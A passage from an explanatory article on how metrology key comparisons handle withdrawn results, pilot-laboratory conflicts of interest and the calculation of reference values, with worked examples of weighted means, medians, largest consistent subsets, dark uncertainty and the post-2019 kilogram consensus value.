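A cannot withdraw its result even after finding and fixing the fault, because a comparison is supposed to show how well A's measurements work in practice, including whether A notices a leak. A's customers were relying on the same pressure standard. If laboratories could withdraw their failures, the database would make them look better than they are.

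Some metrologists have read the rules less strictly. In *Proposed guidelines for the evaluation of key comparison data*, a draft for discussion, Bich, Cox and colleagues (2002) suggested that if the results differed by more than their uncertainties could explain, the pilot should identify the discrepant laboratories, discuss the matter with them and obtain corrected values and uncertainties where appropriate. If some of these laboratories provided no correction but were prepared to withdraw, the pilot would delete their results and start the analysis again. The pilot would do all this before Draft A, and only if time and money allowed. Bich and colleagues called this period "the only realistic opportunity" because the arrangement restricted changes once the participants had seen the results. That is a fair reading of the restriction, but they also quoted the rule that an anomalous result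 stands if the laboratory finds no numerical error, which is hard to reconcile with a broader search for corrections.

Ten years later, Härtig and Kniel (2012), two metrologists at PTB, also proposed letting participants withdraw voluntarily. Under the rules for gear measurement comparisons they proposed in *Valuable Advices on Comparison Rules for Unambiguous Evaluation of Measurement Results*, participants would see the first results and could check their own again, but the pilot would not remove any outliers. Either scheme would probably make the reference value less affected by outliers, but would leave a less complete record of which laboratories had measured wrongly.

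At least one committee accepted new results after the participants had seen Draft A. The *Report of the 3rd meeting* (2003) of CCAUV, the acoustics, ultrasound and vibration committee, describes an ultrasound comparison, CCAUV.U-K2, in which one laboratory's results were outliers and it submitted new ones while the participants were discussing Draft A. All the participants at the committee's 2001 meeting agreed to include the new results, and the BIPM's deputy director, Andrew Wallard, later confirmed that this was acceptable. But besides everyone's consent, the arrangement required a clear failure of the travelling standard or something else that invalidated the comparison. Nothing in the meeting report suggests such a failure. The committee decided to keep the outliers out of the reference value but show them in the degrees of equivalence. The case suggests that the rule depends partly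 on participants being willing to refuse a colleague's request.

The official remedy for institute A is to repair the leak and request a bilateral comparison with the pilot or another participant, which should take place as soon as possible after the main comparison. It counts as a new comparison, so the 51 Pa remains in the original report. In the ultrasound case, the committee planned to finish the report only after a bilateral comparison between China's NIM and NPL. Schmid and colleagues advise laboratories to join another regional comparison instead if one is due within a reasonable time, because a bilateral comparison takes extra work to organise and to link to the original results.

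A bilateral comparison may also be less blind than the original comparison. CCEM notes that the partner is often the original pilot, because the pilot has easy access to the travelling standards. If A measures the same instrument again, it will already know from the report roughly what answer to expect.

Under the general rules, if the participants disagree about what the results mean and neither they nor the committees can resolve the dispute, it goes to the CIPM. In the mass committee, the working group that organised the comparison first advises the committee's strategy group. If that doesn't resolve the dispute, the committee's president decides. The president consults statisticians and technical experts if needed, and involves the CIPM only if the issue matters to other committees. The comparison report then describes the disagreement and how the decision was made.

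### The pilot's conflict of interest

The pilot is one of the laboratories under test, but it also collects the results, decides which look anomalous, calculates the reference value and writes the report. If its own value is anomalous, it can see the size and direction of the discrepancy, which it must not tell other laboratories about their own results. The BIPM rules do not require it to submit its result to a third party before it sees the others'. The photometry committee's Relative Data don't solve this problem either, because the pilot needs the full ratios to calculate them.

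The pilot normally measures the standard before sending it out, so it has at least one value before the others report. But it usually measures again later, and may then have several values that could count as its result, as NPL did in the pressure comparison. Lewis and Coveney now tell pilots to use only one result, usually the first. This removes most of the choice, although a pilot could still revise its calculation or its uncertainty after seeing the other results. Such a revision might leave little trace, so a lack of recorded cases would be weak evidence that pilots don't do this.

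In the electricity committee's comparisons, a support group, normally the pilot and three experts from participating institutes, checks the pilot's calculations and reviews the first version of Draft A. This should catch mistakes and biased analysis, but the group reviews the draft only after the pilot has seen all the data.

The committee has a stricter procedure for bilateral comparisons in which the pilot did not take part in the earlier, larger comparison. Both laboratories send their results to a third party, such as the chair of the relevant working group, who forwards them to the pilot. EURAMET also uses a third party in its "hybrid" comparisons, in which an institute compares its own measurement with a routine calibration by another institute. A pilot in an ordinary key comparison could similarly send its first value and uncertainty budget to the committee's chair before any participant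 reports. This would take very little effort, and it is surprising that the general rules don't require it.

### Earlier results and inflated uncertainties

Participants may also know something about the standard from an earlier comparison. The acoustics committee dealt with this in CCAUV.A-K1, a comparison of microphones. Dr Nedzelnitsky of NIST thought that the report should include all the data, including the laboratories' measured values. The meeting decided against it, because publishing the values would have ruled out reusing the microphones. Withholding them kept the next comparison blind but made the current one harder for readers to check. The photometry committee gives more weight to checking, and wants others to be able to reproduce the final results from the values in Draft A.

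A cautious laboratory can also protect itself without knowing the other results, by overstating its uncertainty. Suppose laboratory A's value is 6 Pa from a reference value with negligible uncertainty. If A declares a standard uncertainty of 2 Pa, its expanded uncertainty is 4 Pa and the two values disagree. If A declares a standard uncertainty of 4 Pa, its expanded uncertainty is 8 Pa and they agree, although its measurement is no better.

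In photometry, participants review each other's uncertainty budgets before they see the results. They have six weeks to send the pilot questions, for instance about an unusually small uncertainty or a missing component, and the pilot passes these on anonymously. A laboratory may then revise its budget, but only to increase the total uncertainty. This helps to catch claimed uncertainties that are too small, but not those that are too large.

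The length committee has a partial remedy for inflated uncertainties. If a laboratory reports a much larger uncertainty than it claims in its published capabilities, Lewis and Coveney expect it to explain why. It may have measured a damaged artefact, for example, or had to use a non-standard procedure. This check doesn't apply to a laboratory with no published capability, but its result can support only a future claim with a similar uncertainty. If A declares 4 Pa to be safe, it will have a less accurate service to offer its customers.

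## How is the reference value calculated when results agree?

Once every laboratory has reported, the pilot has a list of values and uncertainties but no correct answer to compare them with. A national institute can check an accredited laboratory's calibration of a weight against a better standard, but nobody can do the same for the national institutes, because none of them ranks above the others. The participants therefore calculate the key comparison reference value (KCRV) from their own results.

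They could also compare the laboratories in pairs, without a reference value. The Consultative Committee for Thermometry points out in its *Guide to the Analysis of CCT Key Comparison Results* (CCT, 2026) that the difference between two results doesn't depend on any reference value. But twelve laboratories make 66 pairs, and a difference between two laboratories doesn't show which of them is in error. With a reference value, each laboratory has a single deviation to explain.

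Metrologists have disagreed about what the reference value means. The participants in the aluminium and silver comparison, CCT-K4, gave it no physical meaning and used it only as a common baseline. The participants in another temperature comparison, CCT-K3, did not calculate one because, as Hornikova and Guthrie explain, they feared readers would take it for a redefinition of the international temperature scale. CCT now defines the reference value as the best estimate of the true value that the comparison's results allow. For example, the scale sets the freezing point of indium at exactly 429.7485 kelvin, but impurities and differences between furnaces make each laboratory's indium freeze at a slightly different temperature. The reference value then estimates the temperature at which ideal indium would freeze. This interpretation seems fair as long as the laboratories' errors don't all lie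 in the same direction.

### The weighted mean

Bich and colleagues, who advised the BIPM's director on uncertainty, proposed a general method in April 2002. Cox (2002), a member of the group, published the guidelines later that year as *The evaluation of key comparison data*. The group called the method Procedure A and recommended it when three conditions hold:

1. The travelling standard is stable, including during transport, and each laboratory reports a value with a standard uncertainty.
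2. Each laboratory obtains its result independently of the others.
3. A Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, centred on the laboratory's value and with the stated uncertainty as its standard deviation, describes what the laboratory knows about the measurand.

Procedure A applies when a single standard travels round all the participants. Comparisons with several standards or more complicated routes, such as CCT-K4 and the long gauge block comparison, need a modified version.

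Let N be the number of laboratories. Laboratory i, where i runs from 1 to N, reports the value xᵢ with standard uncertainty u(xᵢ). The pilot calculates the weighted mean, y, in which each value has a weight of one divided by the square of its uncertainty:

y = [x₁/u²(x₁) + … + x_N/u²(x_N)] / [1/u²(x₁) + … + 1/u²(x_N)]

The standard uncertainty of the mean, u(y), follows from the same weights:

1/u²(y) = 1/u²(x₁) + … + 1/u²(x_N)

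These weights give the mean the smallest possible uncertainty. Suppose two laboratories weigh the same object with standard uncertainties of 1 and 2 micrograms (µg), and the first gets a share w of the total weight. The square of the mean's uncertainty is then w² × 1² + (1 − w)² × 2². It is smallest when w is 0.8, so the first laboratory's result counts four times as much as the second's. The mean then has a standard uncertainty of 0.89 µg. With equal weights the uncertainty would be 1.12 µg, which is worse than the 1 µg from using the first laboratory alone.

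### Testing whether the results agree

The weighted mean is a sensible reference value only if the stated uncertainties can explain the differences between the results. To test this, the pilot divides each laboratory's distance from y by the laboratory's stated uncertainty, squares the ratio and adds up the squares:

χ²_obs = (x₁ − y)²/u²(x₁) + … + (x_N − y)²/u²(x_N)

If the stated uncertainties are right, this "chi-squared" value will on average equal the number of degrees of freedom, ν = N − 1. ν is one less than the number of laboratories because the pilot calculated y from the same results, which makes them lie slightly closer to y than to the true value. A comparison fails the test if a value drawn from a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom would exceed χ²_obs less than 5% of the time. One comparison in twenty will therefore fail by chance, even if every laboratory has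 stated its uncertainty correctly.

Now an example with invented numbers. Four laboratories measure how far a travelling weight's mass lies above its nominal value.

| Laboratory | Value, xᵢ (µg) | Standard uncertainty, u(xᵢ) (µg) | 1/u²(xᵢ) | Share of the weight | Contribution to chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 57% | 0.08 |
| B | 11 | 2 | 0.25 | 14% | 0.13 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 0.25 | 14% | 0.41 |
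| D | 12 | 2 | 0.25 | 14% | 0.73 |

The weights add up to 1.75, which gives:

y = (10 × 1 + 11 × 0.25 + 9 × 0.25 + 12 × 0.25)/1.75 = 18/1.75 = 10.29 µg

u(y) = 1/√1.75 = 0.76 µg

Before rounding, the contributions to chi-squared add up to 1.36. With three degrees of freedom the limit is 7.81, so the results pass. If the uncertainties are right, chance would produce a larger value about 72% of the time. The pilot can therefore propose 10.29 µg as the reference value, with a standard uncertainty of 0.76 µg.

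A pass doesn't prove that the uncertainties are right, since laboratories that overstate theirs pass more easily. With so few results, the test can also miss a large error. If A had reported 14 µg instead of 10, the weighted mean would have been 12.57 µg, higher than any of the other three results, but chi-squared would have been only 5.93. CCT warns that tests on small sets of results have little power, and recommends rejecting consistency at a probability of 10% instead of 5%. That would lower the limit to 6.25, but these results would still pass.

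For chemistry comparisons, CCQM (2013) recommends treating the test as advice. If chi-squared is below N − 1, it is normally safe to assume that the results are consistent, and if it is above the limit, they are inconsistent. In between, where 5.93 falls, the working group must judge. The case for assuming consistency is stronger if most of the laboratories agreed in at least three earlier comparisons on similar materials, and weaker if the substance is new to them or many of them used a new method. CCQM considers it rare for results to have no hidden differences between laboratories.

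### What weighting rewards and risks

In the original example, A has more weight than the other three laboratories combined. This is appropriate if A's uncertainty is correct. A may have spent years studying its balance and mass standards, and a method that didn't account for this would lose information.

But A's weight depends on A's own estimate of its uncertainty. If A claimed 0.5 µg instead of 1 µg, its share would rise from 57% to 84%, and the reference value would move to 10.11 µg, closer to A's result. If A claimed 1 µg but had overlooked a source of error, and its real uncertainty was 3 µg, the pilot would still publish a standard uncertainty of 0.76 µg for the reference value. The correct figure for those weights would be 1.78 µg. A simple average of the four results would be more reliable, with an uncertainty of 1.15 µg.

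Chunovkina and Cox (2003), in *A Model-Based Approach to Key Comparison Data Evaluation*, describe the same danger. When the weighted mean isn't justified, the result with the smallest uncertainty pulls the reference value towards itself, and the pilot understates the uncertainty of both the reference value and each laboratory's deviation from it. The pilot may then misjudge which results are consistent. Chunovkina, Ciarlini and colleagues (2004), in *Handling and Treatment of Measurement Data from Different Groups or Sources*, add that the weighted mean may be unjustified if the participants haven't agreed on one another's uncertainty budgets. The photometry committee's review of budgets before Draft A reduces this risk.

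Weights can differ greatly between laboratories. Hornikova and Guthrie found that the largest stated uncertainty in a comparison was often up to four or five times the smallest, but quite a few comparisons had ratios of 10 to 15, and one had a ratio of more than 300. Because the weights depend on the square of the uncertainty, the laboratory with the smallest uncertainty gets 25 times the weight of the one with the largest when the ratio is 5, and 90,000 times when it is 300.

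CCQM's own worked example shows that one laboratory can strongly influence the weighted mean even when the results are consistent. It uses simulated data, modelled on a comparison of lead in wine, in which six laboratories report between 2.910 and 2.951 milligrams per kilogram. Chi-squared is 1.50, well below N − 1 = 5. Yet the weighted mean, 2.941, is higher than five of the six results, because the laboratory that reported 2.951 has about half the weight. The calculation is correct, but the other laboratories might reasonably want to look closely at that laboratory's uncertainty budget.

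At the October 2002 meeting of the acoustics committee, CCAUV, Dr Filliben of NIST strongly opposed the weighted mean and feared that pilot laboratories would adopt it widely because the new guidelines favoured it. The BIPM's director, Dr Quinn, replied that the guidelines were only guidance and that publishing them would encourage experts to argue for or against them. Some delegates disagreed with Filliben because their pil
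ot laboratories had tried several methods and found negligible differences. In the vibration comparison, five methods gave reference values within 0.1% of each other for one type of accelerometer. For the other type, the methods agreed that closely only up to 2 kilohertz, and the participants decided not to give reference values above that frequency.

Quinn was right that the weighted mean would not become the only method. Of eleven thermometry comparisons listed by CCT, five used the weighted mean, two used the simple mean and two used the median. The BIPM reported a review of 33 mass comparisons, in which pilot laboratories most often used the median or the weighted mean. The delegates' evidence addresses only part of Filliben's concern, because although different methods usually give similar values when the results agree, the stated uncertainty of the reference value can still depend heavily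 on one laboratory's claim.

### Simple means, caps and supplied values

The simple mean gives every laboratory the same weight. In the example it is 10.50 µg, and A's share drops to 25%. CCQM accepts it when the laboratories' uncertainties are similar, since the two means are then almost the same.

The unweighted mean's uncertainty is harder to estimate. Pilots usually calculate it from the scatter of the results, which here gives 0.65 µg. This is smaller than the weighted mean's 0.76 µg only because the four results happen to lie unusually close together. The stated uncertainties give a larger value, √(1² + 2² + 2² + 2²)/4 = 0.90 µg. CCQM therefore prefers the weighted mean when results are clearly consistent, and especially when chi-squared is below N − 1.

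The radioactivity section of the committee for ionizing radiation used the simple mean until 2013. Pommé and Keightley (2013) wrote in *Determination of KCRV, u(KCRV) & DoE* that the simple mean is unaffected by wrong uncertainties but makes poor use of good ones, and that its own uncertainty can be too small when results agree by chance. In May 2013, the section replaced it with a "power-moderated" mean, in which the weights may depend on a smaller power of the uncertainty than the square (CCRI(II), 2013). With a power of 1, for example, A would have 40% of the weight. According to *Determination of a reference value and its uncertainty through a power-moderated mean*, the method approaches the ordinary weighted mean when the results are consistent.

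Another option is to cap the weights. The default in photometry is a weighted mean with a *cut-off*, where the pilot raises any uncertainty below the cut-off to that value before calculating the weights. CCPR sets the cut-off at the average of all the stated uncertainties that are no larger than the median. In the example the median is 2 µg, so the average includes all four uncertainties and the cut-off is (1 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1.75 µg. The pilot uses 1.75 µg instead of 1 µg for A, and A's share drops from 57% to 30%. If A had claimed 0.5 µg, its share would have been 34% with the cut-off and 84% without it. The pilot also adds the uncertainty of the transfer to each laboratory's uncertainty, which evens out the weights further, but the example leaves this out.

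CCT also asks for some way to stop one result from dominating "automatically" because its uncertainty is unusually small. But the method it favours adds the same extra variance to every result, and only when the results scatter too widely. In the example the scatter is small, so the pilot would add nothing and A would keep its 57%. The photometry cut-off applies even when the results agree, and gives better protection against an overconfident laboratory whose result happens to lie near the others.

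The participants can also take the reference value from a single laboratory. Hornikova and Guthrie found comparisons that used the pilot's value, such as the BIPM's, and others that used the travelling standard's nominal value. In chemistry, if the working group considers only one participant qualified to set the reference value, CCQM uses that participant's value and uncertainty. A value from the BIPM would suit a continuing programme such as its voltage comparisons, because the reference would stay the same when another institute joined. But any error in that one standard would shift every other laboratory's deviation by the same amount.

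| Method | Reference value (µg) | Standard uncertainty (µg) | A's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 10.29 | 0.76 | 57% |
| Weighted mean with photometry cut-off | 10.46 | 0.86 | 30% |
| Simple mean, using stated uncertainties | 10.50 | 0.90 | 25% |
| A's value alone | 10.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

The four reference values lie within 0.5 µg of each other, which is less than any laboratory's standard uncertainty. Even so, a participant who knew the results could favour the method that put its own laboratory closest to the reference value. Like Possolo, CCT wants participants to choose the method only after the data are in, but to agree on general principles in the protocol. CCPR starts from a default and allows a different method only if the default causes serious problems. The participants should discuss any change before Draft A, and the pilot must not show them data that might reveal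 which result belongs to which laboratory. This makes it harder for participants to choose a method that favours their own laboratory.

### When laboratories share an error

Procedure A's second condition, independence, is often the hardest to meet. Suppose A calibrated D's mass standards, and all of A's 1 µg uncertainty comes from A's own mass standard. If that standard is wrong, D's result contains the same error. D's uncertainty of 2 µg consists of the 1 µg inherited from A and √3 = 1.73 µg of its own.

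If the pilot overlooks the connection, A's error effectively has a weight of 57% + 14% = 71%. The ordinary formula still gives an uncertainty of 0.76 µg for the weighted mean, but the correct figure is 0.86 µg. The chi-squared test is unlikely to reveal the problem, because the shared error tends to bring A's and D's results closer together.

The pilot can correct for this with a *covariance*, a number that describes how much two results share the same errors. Here the best weight for D is zero, because D's result contains A's error plus a further error of its own, so it adds no information about the travelling weight once A's result is in the average. The reference value becomes 15/1.5 = 10.00 µg, with a standard uncertainty of 0.82 µg. The pilot still calculates D's deviation from this value.

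Several committees exclude results that depend on another participant's calibration from the reference value. CCT accepts traceability through another participant as a reason to leave a result out. CCRI(II) normally accepts only results from primary techniques, which don't rely on another laboratory's calibration, but makes an exception for radioactive gases. In the ultrasound comparison CCAUV.U-K2, the pilot's report to CCAUV included only four of the seven original participants because the other three had no primary standard. CCPR requires laboratories to be independent to take part at all, so its example calculation sets every covariance between them to zero.

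Exclusion works less well when laboratories share a method or similar equipment instead of a calibration. Chunovkina and colleagues argue that comparisons can't be limited to fully independent laboratories, and that even a careful study of the uncertainty budgets leaves the covariances partly arbitrary. Pilots often set them to zero because they are hard to estimate. Chunovkina and Cox proposed avoiding covariances by using a simple mean and calculating its uncertainty only from the variation in each laboratory's own repeated results. That uncertainty doesn't cover errors that stay constant within a laboratory, so the reference value is closer to an agreed baseline than to an estimate of the true value.

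All participants in the pressure comparison used mercury manometers, for example, so an error in the accepted density of mercury would have shifted all their results together. CCT notes that no statistical method can detect such a shift from the results alone. The reference value would then be wrong, but the laboratories' deviations from it could still be useful for comparing the laboratories with one another.

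## What happens to the reference value when results disagree?

A fifth laboratory, E, measures the travelling weight from the earlier example and reports 18 µg, with a standard uncertainty of 2 µg. The other four had reported 10, 11, 9 and 12 µg, with standard uncertainties of 1 µg for A and 2 µg for the rest. The weighted mean of all five is 11.25 µg, and chi-squared is 14.4. With four degrees of freedom the limit is 9.49, so the test fails. If everyone's uncertainties were right, chance would produce this much scatter only about 0.6% of the time.

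E alone contributes 11.4 of the 14.4. Bich and colleagues call a result discrepant if its distance from the weighted mean is more than twice the standard uncertainty of that distance. Only E's result is discrepant, with a distance of 6.75 µg against a limit of 3.74 µg. The pilot asks E to check for numerical errors. E finds none, so its result stands, and the pilot still needs a reference value.

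The right remedy depends on what went wrong, and five results aren't enough to determine that. E may have made a blunder, in which case its result is no use for estimating the weight. Or all five laboratories may have understated their uncertainties, and E's result was furthest out by chance.

### Taking the middle value

The median of the five reported values is 11 µg, which is laboratory B's result. It would still be 11 µg if E had reported 180, and no laboratory can pull the median towards its own result by claiming a tiny uncertainty. Bich and colleagues therefore proposed using the median, which they called Procedure B, for comparisons that fail the chi-squared test when nobody can correct or remove the discrepant results. They considered it suitable if no more than about a third of the results are discrepant and each laboratory's result is equally likely to be too high or too low.

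Procedure B still needs an uncertainty for the median, and it gets one by simulation:

1. The pilot gives each laboratory a bell curve, centred on its value, with its stated uncertainty as the standard deviation.
2. A computer draws one random value from each curve, say 10.4, 13.1, 8.2, 11.5 and 17.3 µg, and records the median, here 11.5 µg.
3. It repeats this a million times.
4. The mean of the million medians becomes the reference value, and their standard deviation becomes its standard uncertainty.

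For these data the reference value is about 11.07 µg, with a standard uncertainty of 1.14 µg. It is slightly above 11 µg because A's small uncertainty keeps most of the low simulated medians near 10 µg, while the high ones spread further.

The drawback of the median is that A's more precise measurement has little influence on the result. That matters less in fields where pilot laboratories distrust the stated uncertainties, and the median has been a common choice in mass comparisons.

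### Dropping laboratories until the rest agree

Maurice Cox of NPL proposed looking for the *largest consistent subset*, the biggest group of laboratories whose results pass the chi-squared test together. The pilot leaves out each laboratory in turn and repeats the test. If no subset passes, it tries leaving out every pair, then every group of three, and so on. If several subsets of the same size pass, it takes the one with the smallest chi-squared value.

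With four laboratories left, the limit is 7.81. Leaving out A, B, C or D gives values between 11.25 and 14.36, all of which fail. Leaving out E gives 1.36, which passes. The reference value goes back to 10.29 µg, with a standard uncertainty of 0.76 µg, and the report shows E 7.71 µg above it.

The length committee adopted a procedure of this kind in September 2005, and Decker and colleagues demonstrated it on a 175 mm block from the long gauge block comparison. Ten of the twelve institutes measured the block as 122 to 194 nm longer than its nominal length. The Slovak institute, SMU, reported 285 nm and the Russian institute, VNIIM, 312 nm. The weighted mean of all twelve was 163 nm, and the results failed the test. Without SMU and VNIIM, the mean was 145 nm and the remaining results passed comfortably.

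The group that passed still included the result from China's NIM, 194 nm, which was 49 nm above the new mean despite a stated standard uncertainty of only 19 nm. That result was also discrepant by the test that Bich and colleagues apply to single results. The search stops at the first group size that passes, so a doubtful result can stay in if enough of the others agree closely.

Under the length committee's procedure, the pilot then tells the excluded laboratories that their data may have a problem, and the participants look for a technical reason. This step matters because a majority can be wrong. Suppose the travelling weight is slightly magnetic. A, B, C and D all use balances that pull it upwards by about 8 µg, while E has shielded its balance and gets the right answer. The median would then be about 7 µg too low. The largest consistent subset would be 7.7 µg too low, with a stated uncertainty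 of only 0.76 µg. The search for that subset would drop E even if E had a stated uncertainty of 0.1 µg and everyone believed it, because the other four would still agree with each other.

### Adding an uncertainty that nobody declared

The pilot can also keep all five results and assume that every laboratory has overlooked some error of roughly the same size. The analytical chemists Michael Thompson and Stephen Ellison named this missing part *dark uncertainty* in 2011. The pilot adds the same extra variance, τ², to the square of each stated uncertainty. One common rule is to increase τ until chi-squared falls to its expected value, N − 1:

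(x₁ − y)²/[u²(x₁) + τ²] + … + (x_N − y)²/[u²(x_N) + τ²] = N − 1

The pilot recalculates the weighted mean, y, at each step, because the weights change with τ. In the example, chi-squared falls from 14.4 to 4 when τ reaches 2.96 µg. A's uncertainty for the calculation is now √(1² + 2.96²) = 3.13 µg and everyone else's is 3.58 µg. A's share of the weight drops from 50% to 25%, and the reference value becomes 11.88 µg, with a standard uncertainty of 1.55 µg.

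| Method | Reference value (µg) | Standard uncertainty (µg) | A's deviation (µg) | E's deviation (µg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean (fails the test) | 11.25 | 0.71 | −1.25 | +6.75 |
| Procedure B | 11.07 | 1.14 | −1.07 | +6.93 |
| Largest consistent subset | 10.29 | 0.76 | −0.29 | +7.71 |
| Dark uncertainty | 11.88 | 1.55 | −1.88 | +6.12 |

Dark uncertainty moves the reference value towards E, the discrepant laboratory, because A now has less weight. The extra variance is necessary only because of E, since without it chi-squared is below its expected value and τ would be zero. If E made a mistake, this method spreads the consequences over the four laboratories that did nothing wrong.

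The method is more convincing when many results scatter widely and no single one stands out. This often happens in chemistry, where laboratories extract and analyse the same substance in different ways. Since November 2020, Ellison has chaired BIPM's *CCQM Task Group on Guidance for the estimation of a consensus KCRV*, which is revising the chemistry committee's guidance and adding newer statistical methods. In photometry, CCPR allows a related model that estimates, for each laboratory, a systematic effect it may have overlooked.

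The thermometry committee (CCT, 2021) argued that if results agree only after the pilot adds dark uncertainty, at least one participant's stated uncertainty must be too low, and that participant shouldn't use it to support a capability claim to customers. But the calculation doesn't identify the participant, and CCT asked whether everyone should then have to increase their uncertainties. Its own later guide nevertheless favours adding a common variance, so CCT seems to have objected more to the lack of a rule for capability claims than to the statistics.

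### Choosing the method before or after the data

In the example, A would do best with the largest consistent subset and E with dark uncertainty. BIPM's general rules require the protocol to name the method, which keeps participants from choosing the one that favors their own results.

Statisticians reasonably object that a protocol that simply prescribed the weighted mean would give 11.25 µg here, with a standard uncertainty of 0.71 µg, which is not credible given the data. In September 2020 the JCRB, the joint committee of the regions and the BIPM, asked for a review of the statistical parts of the rules. The review went to a task group with members from all six regions, led by Antonio Possolo of NIST.

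Possolo's group proposed that participants agree in the protocol on how to select a method, then select it once the results are in. The protocol would also have to provide for inconsistent results, including any dark uncertainty. The group wanted results excluded only for "substantive and documented causes", such as a known fault in the apparatus. A statistical test could flag a result but could not justify excluding it. Every participant would get a degree of equivalence, even if its result was excluded from the reference value. As a check, the group suggested recalculating each laboratory's deviation from a reference value that leaves out its own result.

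Under these rules, the pilot could not drop E just because the other four agreed. It would need to find the leak, the wrong correction or the magnetic balance. This requirement would have protected E if E was right. But if E had made a mistake that nobody found, its result would have stayed in the calculation, and the pilot would probably have turned to the median or dark uncertainty.

According to BIPM's *Report of the 44th Meeting of the JCRB* (2021), all the regional organizations but one agreed with the proposal. EURAMET sent comments, some of them substantial, and the JCRB passed everything on to the Consultative Committees, which raised several objections. BIPM (2022) recorded that the committees for electricity, mass, chemistry, and time and frequency doubted whether the general rules were the right place for so much detail. The chemistry and photometry committees saw possible conflicts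 with their own policies, while the photometry and thermometry committees worried about complicated effects on capability claims. The committees also held very different views on dark uncertainty.

In March 2023 the JCRB's chairman, Martin Milton, asked the meeting to close the matter without revising the rules, and suggested that the committees use the group's work in their own guidelines (minutes in BIPM, 2023). The recent changes listed in *JCRB Report* (Yamazawa, 2025) concern other documents, so the rules apparently stayed as they were. The proposal failed as a general rule, but some fields use parts of it. The inorganic analysis group in chemistry had already decided to choose its method after seeing the results, and the thermometry committee now recommends doing the same.

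In practice the two positions are closer than they look. Possolo's draft kept a provision under which the pilot uses the most appropriate method, "normally that proposed in the protocol", subject to confirmation by the participants and the committee. A protocol can also prescribe a decision procedure instead of a single formula, such as the *Decision tree for key comparisons*, which Possolo and three co-authors published in 2021. It tests whether the results scatter more than their uncertainties allow, whether they lie symmetrically about their centre, and whether they look Gaussian. These tests lead to a recommended statistical model, for example a form of weighted mean if the results are consistent and Gaussian, or a model with dark uncertainty if they scatter too much.

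Committing to such a tree in advance would let the method depend on the data while giving participants little room to favour themselves. But with only five laboratories, a test for symmetry can detect only the most extreme asymmetry, and a small change in one laboratory's value might lead to a different model.

### Publishing no reference value

The arrangement also lets a Consultative Committee decide, in exceptional cases and for technical reasons, that a reference value is not appropriate. The report then gives only the differences between pairs of laboratories. CCT-K3 and part of the vibration comparison had no reference value.

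The example has ten pairs. E differs from A by 8 µg, with an expanded uncertainty of 4.5 µg, and from B, C and D by 7, 9 and 6 µg, each with an expanded uncertainty of 5.7 µg. All the other pairs agree. A reader can see that E disagrees with every other laboratory, and the pilot doesn't have to decide who is right. But E no longer has a single published deviation, and later comparisons have no common value to link to. Publishing only the pairwise differences is an honest solution when the laboratories have split into two groups, but probably excessive when a single laboratory is out of line.

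### The kilogram since 2019

The mass committee, CCM, faced a harder version of the problem because it had to tell the world's laboratories what a kilogram was while the best experiments disagreed. Until 20 May 2019, the kilogram was the mass of the International Prototype of the Kilogram, a platinum-iridium cylinder kept at Sèvres. It is now defined using a fixed value of the Planck constant, so any institute with a good enough experiment can in principle realise the unit itself.

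Two kinds of experiment can realise the kilogram with an uncertainty of a few tens of micrograms or less. A Kibble balance holds up a weight with an electromagnetic force and measures that force through electrical standards tied to the Planck constant. The X-ray crystal density method calculates the number of atoms in a nearly perfect silicon-28 sphere from its volume and the spacing of the atoms, converts that number to a mass, and adds the mass of the sphere's thin surface layers.

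Stock and Davidson (2026) write in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* that eight measurements of the Planck constant were available in 2017, before the new definition came into force, and that some differed by as much as four standard uncertainties. This worried CCM, because if every institute had calibrated its customers' weights from its own experiment, those weights would have disagreed too. CCM therefore asked the institutes to use an agreed *consensus value* until their experiments agree within their uncertainties. It updates the value after each comparison of the experiments.

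The BIPM has organised three of these comparisons. The institutes measure 1 kg standards with their own experiments, and the BIPM then weighs those standards against its working standards. The working standards preserve the mass of the old prototype, so they provide a fixed baseline. In the table, −10 µg means that an experiment gives a standard a mass 10 µg lower than the BIPM's value on the old scale. NRC, Canada's institute, uses a Kibble balance, and PTB uses silicon spheres.

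| Comparison | NRC (µg) | PTB (µg) | Reference value (µg) | Consensus value that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, 7 institutes | −3.4 ± 11.8 | −39.9 ± 12.8 | −18.8 ± 7.5 | 1 kg − 2 µg, from February 2021 |
| 2021, 9 institutes | +3.8 ± 11.2 | −46.3 ± 14.2 | −15.2 ± 7.4 | 1 kg − 7 µg, from March 2023 |
| 2024, 10 institutes | +9.5 ± 11.8 | −18.5 ± 13.7 | −10.7 ± 6.4 | 1 kg − 12 µg, from March 2026 |

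The figures after ± are standard uncertainties, and the reference values are weighted means. In 2021 the results from NRC and PTB, which had the smallest uncertainties, differed by 50 µg, nearly three times the standard uncertainty of the difference. The whole set would still have passed a chi-squared test, because the published figures give about 8.9, against a limit of 15.5, if one ignores any shared errors. The other seven institutes had standard uncertainties of 23 to 108 µg, and their results were easily consistent with the rest, which hid the disagreement between NRC and PTB.

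Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2026), in *Key comparison of kilogram realizations*, report that PTB later found an error in its analysis of X-ray spectra, which had sometimes overestimated the background and therefore underestimated the oxygen on the silicon spheres. Correcting this and a small related effect raised the mass by about 15 µg, and older data indicated that a similar error had affected PTB's results in 2019 and 2021. A search for the largest consistent subset would have kept PTB in both rounds, because all the results passed the consistency test together. Finding the error required an investigation of the X-ray equipment, which supports the task group's view that a good reason for excluding or correcting a result has to come from the laboratory.

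In the first two comparisons, NIST declared its own unexplained error by including a dark uncertainty of about 24 µg in its budget, which made up most of its total uncertainty of 27 µg. After detailed investigations, it reduced the dark uncertainty to about 9 µg for the third. A laboratory that declares its unexplained error in this way avoids CCT's difficulty, because its stated uncertainty already covers the error and other laboratories don't have to share it.

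The third comparison also left out some results. The reference value excludes Chinese Taipei's laboratory, although its result was close to the others, because Chinese Taipei is not a member state of the Metre Convention. Stock and colleagues also discarded one of NIM's two weights. NIM's value for that weight was 163 µg above the BIPM's, while its value for the other was 32 µg below. NIM had measured both on the same balance, so the weight or its handling was a more likely cause than the balance.

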